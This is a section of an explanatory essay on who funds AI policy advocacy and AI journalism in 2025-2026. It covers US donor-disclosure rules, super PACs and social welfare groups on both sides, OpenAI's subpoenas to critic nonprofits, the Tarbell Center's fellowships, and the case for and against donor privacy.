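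## 2025 and 2026: advocacy groups, sponsored journalism and undisclosed political donations

Most large grants to AI evaluators appear in public databases. The money behind campaigns for and against AI regulation is harder to trace, because US law lets some political groups keep their donors secret. Both sides have such groups and accuse each other of hiding their funders.

### What charities, social welfare groups and super PACs must reveal

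Under the US tax code, a 501(c)(3) charity can educate the public and do limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) social welfare group can lobby without limit and do some election work. A super PAC exists to influence elections and can raise unlimited sums, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

| | Charity | Social welfare group | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
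| Supporting or opposing candidates | Banned | Allowed, if it isn't the group's main activity | Its main purpose |
| Donors it must name in public | None | Usually none, except people who give specifically to pay for election advertising | Everyone who gives more than $200 in a year |

A donor can stay anonymous by giving to a social welfare group that then funds a super PAC. Suppose an AI company gives $5 million to a social welfare group with a budget of $10 million. The group spends $6 million on lobbying and gives $4 million to a super PAC. The super PAC must report the $4 million, but its report names the social welfare group as the donor and doesn't mention the company. The company would break the law if it told the group to pass the money on, since nobody may make a political donation in someone else's name, but this is very hard to prove without a written instruction.

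A charity may also give a social welfare group money for research or public education, but not for election work. The group can then spend more of its other income on elections.

### Political money on both sides

Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, has to name its donors, who include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its partner, Build American AI, is a social welfare group that runs advertising campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors. Model Republic, an online publication, analysed Innovation Council Action, a group that favours President Trump's approach to AI, and reported that the group's donors were unknown.

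Supporters of regulation use the same structures. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a social welfare group that works with two super PACs, one for each party. Anthropic deserves credit for announcing the gift, but the public learned of it only because Anthropic chose to tell them, since Public First Action could have kept it secret. In July, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a personal gift from Dario Amodei. That gift could not have stayed secret, because a super PAC has to name a donor of that size.

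Other groups on this side have been less open. The Secure AI Project, which promotes AI safety laws in Republican-led states, does not publicly disclose its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. Its leader and policy director used to work at Open Philanthropy. When the newspaper asked about the group, a spokesman replied that the public overwhelmingly supported guardrails on AI, which doesn't tell legislators who is paying for the advice they get.

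Humans First campaigns for AI rules among Trump's supporters. More than 60 people loyal to Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes effective altruists' role in the group's origins, which led some Trump allies to wonder whether the group was "astroturf", a campaign that rich interests disguise as a popular one. The signatories may well be sincere, but they and the president would want to know who had organised the letter.

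The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups have also backed videos by social media influencers. American election rules don't clearly require influencers to say that a political group has paid them, so viewers may be even less able to tell who paid for a message than readers of a campaign letter.

Super PACs and candidates have to name their donors, so outsiders can sometimes correct a false impression. Brockman wanted Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who supported state AI safety laws, to lose his primary in June 2026. But Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that the biggest donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Brockman's donations therefore did not represent the view of the whole company.

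### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to ask some of its critics who funded them. Elon Musk had sued the company over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. During the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legally binding demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, which had three staff and was working on SB 53, a California bill that would make AI companies publish their safety plans. Another was The Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. A man knocked on Johnston's door with the papers on the evening of 19 August, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (2025).

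In a post quoted by Fortune's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company investigated Encode because it had supported Musk's side in the lawsuit and its funding was not "fully disclosed". Kwon said OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and denied that it had opposed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the advocacy groups of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

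The question was fair because Musk owned a competitor, Encode had filed a brief in his case, and a judge would have wanted to know whether he had paid for it. Federal appeals courts already require outside groups to disclose whether a party to the case helped fund their briefs.

Johnston wrote, in a passage quoted by Fortune, that if OpenAI had asked only about Musk's money, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead, OpenAI demanded what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner and former employee The Midas Project had spoken to about the restructuring. Such a list would not show who funds the group, but it could deter people from talking to it.

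The groups denied the suspected ties. Encode and another target, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, said they had no links with Musk or Meta, The Decoder reported. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said the documents OpenAI wanted about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did not exist, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #15*. Johnston pointed out that his group had called OpenAI "saintly in comparison" with Musk's xAI, which would be odd if Musk were funding the group. OpenAI produced no public evidence that Musk had funded Encode or The Midas Project.

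The subpoenas did some damage anyway. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of the news coverage, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. He suggested that making a group uninsurable could silence it as effectively as intimidation. There is no proof that OpenAI intended this, but a company with its legal budget should expect a broad subpoena to seriously burden an organisation with one employee.

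If undisclosed funding raises "legitimate questions" about Encode, Kwon should also ask them about Build American AI, the partner of the super PAC that OpenAI's own president, Brockman, supports. Encode broke no rule by keeping some donors private, and Build American AI has the same right. Brockman gives his own money, so OpenAI isn't responsible for his choices.

### Vitalik Buterin's gift

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which OpenAI also subpoenaed, did have a known link to Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015. By 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was a much more important donor. In 2021 he had given FLI about $665 million on paper in Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency.

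FLI was open about who the donor was, although as a charity it could have kept Buterin's name off the public record. That same year, it announced research fellowships named after him. The size of the gift attracted wide attention only in 2024, when Politico reported it from FLI's tax return. FLI has described the gift as unconditional, so Buterin has no formal say in how FLI spends it.

Unlike a yearly grant, a gift like this doesn't depend on Buterin renewing it, so FLI can displease him or anyone else without running out of money. The gift also lets FLI campaign with very little outside support, so its budget is a poor measure of how many people agree with it.

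### AI companies' money in child safety and local news

OpenAI has also funded groups that the public might take for its critics. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents about technology, jointly proposed a California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign. Both organisations announced the partnership, so voters could see that a company was helping to write rules for its own product.

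A related group, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, was less clear about OpenAI's role. The San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was funding the coalition, and that some child-safety organisations the coalition had approached for support had not known this. The mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath were in a similar position. A child-safety group might have decided that the proposals were good whoever paid for them, but it needed to know about the funding before endorsing them. Its support was valuable to OpenAI because of its reputation with parents.

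OpenAI's support for local journalism has been easier to see. According to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the company has put another $10 million into fellowships run by the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news. Half is cash and half is credits for OpenAI's products, and OpenAI is the only funder of this round. The fellows mainly help newsrooms use AI, so OpenAI has less opportunity to influence stories than if it were paying reporters to cover the company. But a newspaper that builds its tools on free OpenAI credits has a reason to hope the credits continue, as METR does with its free tokens.

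### The Tarbell Center's fellowships

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to cover AI. It trains its fellows for three months, places them in newsrooms for nine months and pays them between $75,000 and $135,000 a year, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Host newsrooms have included Bloomberg, Time, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News.

Nearly all of the Tarbell Center's money comes from AI safety donors. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in grants since 2022. Coefficient Giving provided 89% of that, Jaan Tallinn 8%, and FLI about 0.6% ($150,000).

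That small FLI grant caused the biggest dispute. A Tarbell fellow wrote the October 2025 NBC News story about OpenAI's subpoenas, and FLI was one of the groups in it. Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC, which then quietly added a disclosure to the story.

OpenAI was right that readers should have been told who funded the reporting. NBC should have disclosed this from the start, and should have dated the disclosure when adding it later. But nobody has shown the story was wrong. OpenAI had sent the subpoenas, and Kwon had publicly defended them days before NBC published. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, called it "telling" that the company was attacking the reporting's funding instead of its findings.

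The disclosure also concerned a minor funder. A reader judging a story about OpenAI might care more that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, both invested in Anthropic. Newsrooms tend to disclose a tie when the funder appears in the story, which leaves out funders with a stake in the subject's main competitor.

Crosson describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Fellows work under their host's editors, and Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Tarbell could make disclosure a condition of each placement, which would be stronger than a request.

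Tarbell's threshold for naming donors is also a little high. Many American nonprofit newsrooms follow a standard that requires them to name anyone who gives $5,000 or more a year. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* adopts it. At least one grant that this standard would cover falls just short of Tarbell's threshold. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, recommended giving Tarbell $10,000 from money he helps to distribute, though Manifund publishes the grant. He wrote that Tarbell's journalists had interviewed him and made fewer factual errors than most. His praise is useful evidence about their work, but he is also someone they may have to investigate.

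The firewalls protect fellows' articles, but Tarbell still influences who gets to write them because it chooses which applicants to train, as the Horizon Institute does for Congress. Newsrooms that want another free reporter next year also have a reason to keep Tarbell happy. NBC announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after its fellow arrived. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that outside money lets these reporters keep working while their colleagues lose their jobs.

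The newspaper's review of the fellows' articles is less convincing. It found that safety and regulation were among their most common topics, but did not compare the articles with those of other AI reporters, who also write about these subjects often. Its list of suspicious topics includes deepfakes, biased models and the energy use of data centres. In 2023 The Citizens had accused effective altruists of distracting people from present harms such as biased algorithms, so articles on these topics are weak evidence that Tarbell's donors were promoting only their own worries.

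In September 2026 the same newspaper turned to Anthropic. The headline and summary of *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) put "independent" in quotation marks and describe the groups' backers as allies of the company. Moskovitz's and Tallinn's investments give this some support, but "allies" describes the field poorly. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, was among the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety also joined the statement (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The statement lists the signatories' affiliations, so readers can take these interests into account.

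Tarbell's influence is likely to grow. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported in October that Tarbell would start giving grants directly to newsrooms. The first two go to the American public broadcaster NPR, which gets $480,000 for a video podcast about AI and $250,000 for a desk that covers power and influence. One of Tarbell's priorities is how AI companies and their political allies influence American politics. This is a good subject, but groups on the other side, such as the Secure AI Project, deserve the same attention. Readers will be able to judge Tarbell's firewalls better by whether its grantees also investigate those groups than by Tarbell's own description of the firewalls.

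Transformer, a publication that Tarbell runs, has stricter written rules than many evaluators. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the publication's main funder and says that any story about Coefficient Giving will disclose the relationship. Staff may not own shares in companies they cover or in funds that specialise in AI. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company and must disclose the marriage when writing about its competitors. Editors must state what they corrected and when. The rules do not cover friendships, which are among the most common ties in AI safety.

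### Donor privacy

Secret giving has a respectable history in the United States. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its list of members, who faced violence and losing their jobs. In 2021 the court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. California had promised to keep the names confidential, but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 forms listing them online.

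AI donors face far less danger than NAACP members did, but some have reason to be nervous. An OpenAI engineer who gives to a candidate the company's president opposes has to do so under their own name. Someone who funded The Midas Project might have expected to be subpoenaed too. If every small donor had to be named, people in the industry who criticise AI companies would probably give less.

The case for secrecy is much weaker when a company gives $20 million to influence an election. Companies don't need protection from an employer, and voters can use the information. The Supreme Court accepted this in 2010, when it allowed unlimited corporate spending on elections but upheld disclosure rules for election advertisements by eight votes to one.

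The American rules fit this distinction badly. An employee who gives $250 to a super PAC appears in a public database, while a company that gives millions to a social welfare group may not. The EU Transparency Register handles this better by requiring non-commercial groups to name only their largest donors. A similar rule for social welfare groups would reveal the main backers of Innovation Council Action and the Secure AI Project without naming small donors. Donors could still evade it by splitting their gifts, so regulators would have to treat linked donors as one.

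### Who paid for a claim and whether it is true

Who funds a group does not show whether AI is dangerous, but both sides often write as though it did. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post passage citing a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. The blog calls the coverage deceptive. Coefficient Giving spends heavily on causes such as malaria prevention, so a total for all its giving is a poor measure of its spending on AI.

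Some critics of AI companies make a similar mistake when they argue that the companies warn of catastrophe only to advertise their products or get rules that shut out competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers that people with no such motive give the same warnings. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without a company job, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or more. Alexander adds that several company leaders gave these warnings before they had companies.

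The survey is good evidence against the advertising theory, though Abdalla and Abdalla's count suggests that academics are less separate from industry than they may seem. The survey shows that the warnings don't depend on Anthropic's share price. But many researchers can share a belief and still be wrong, so whether the warnings are correct depends on the technical arguments.

A funder matters less when readers can check a claim for themselves. Anyone could confirm that OpenAI had sent the subpoenas, so FLI's grant to Tarbell hardly affects that part of NBC's story. The grant matters more for whether "intimidation" was a fair word and which critics the reporter chose to quote. An undisclosed donor matters most when there is little to check, as when the Secure AI Project tells a state senator that a bill will prevent severe harm and the senator has to rely on the group's judgement.
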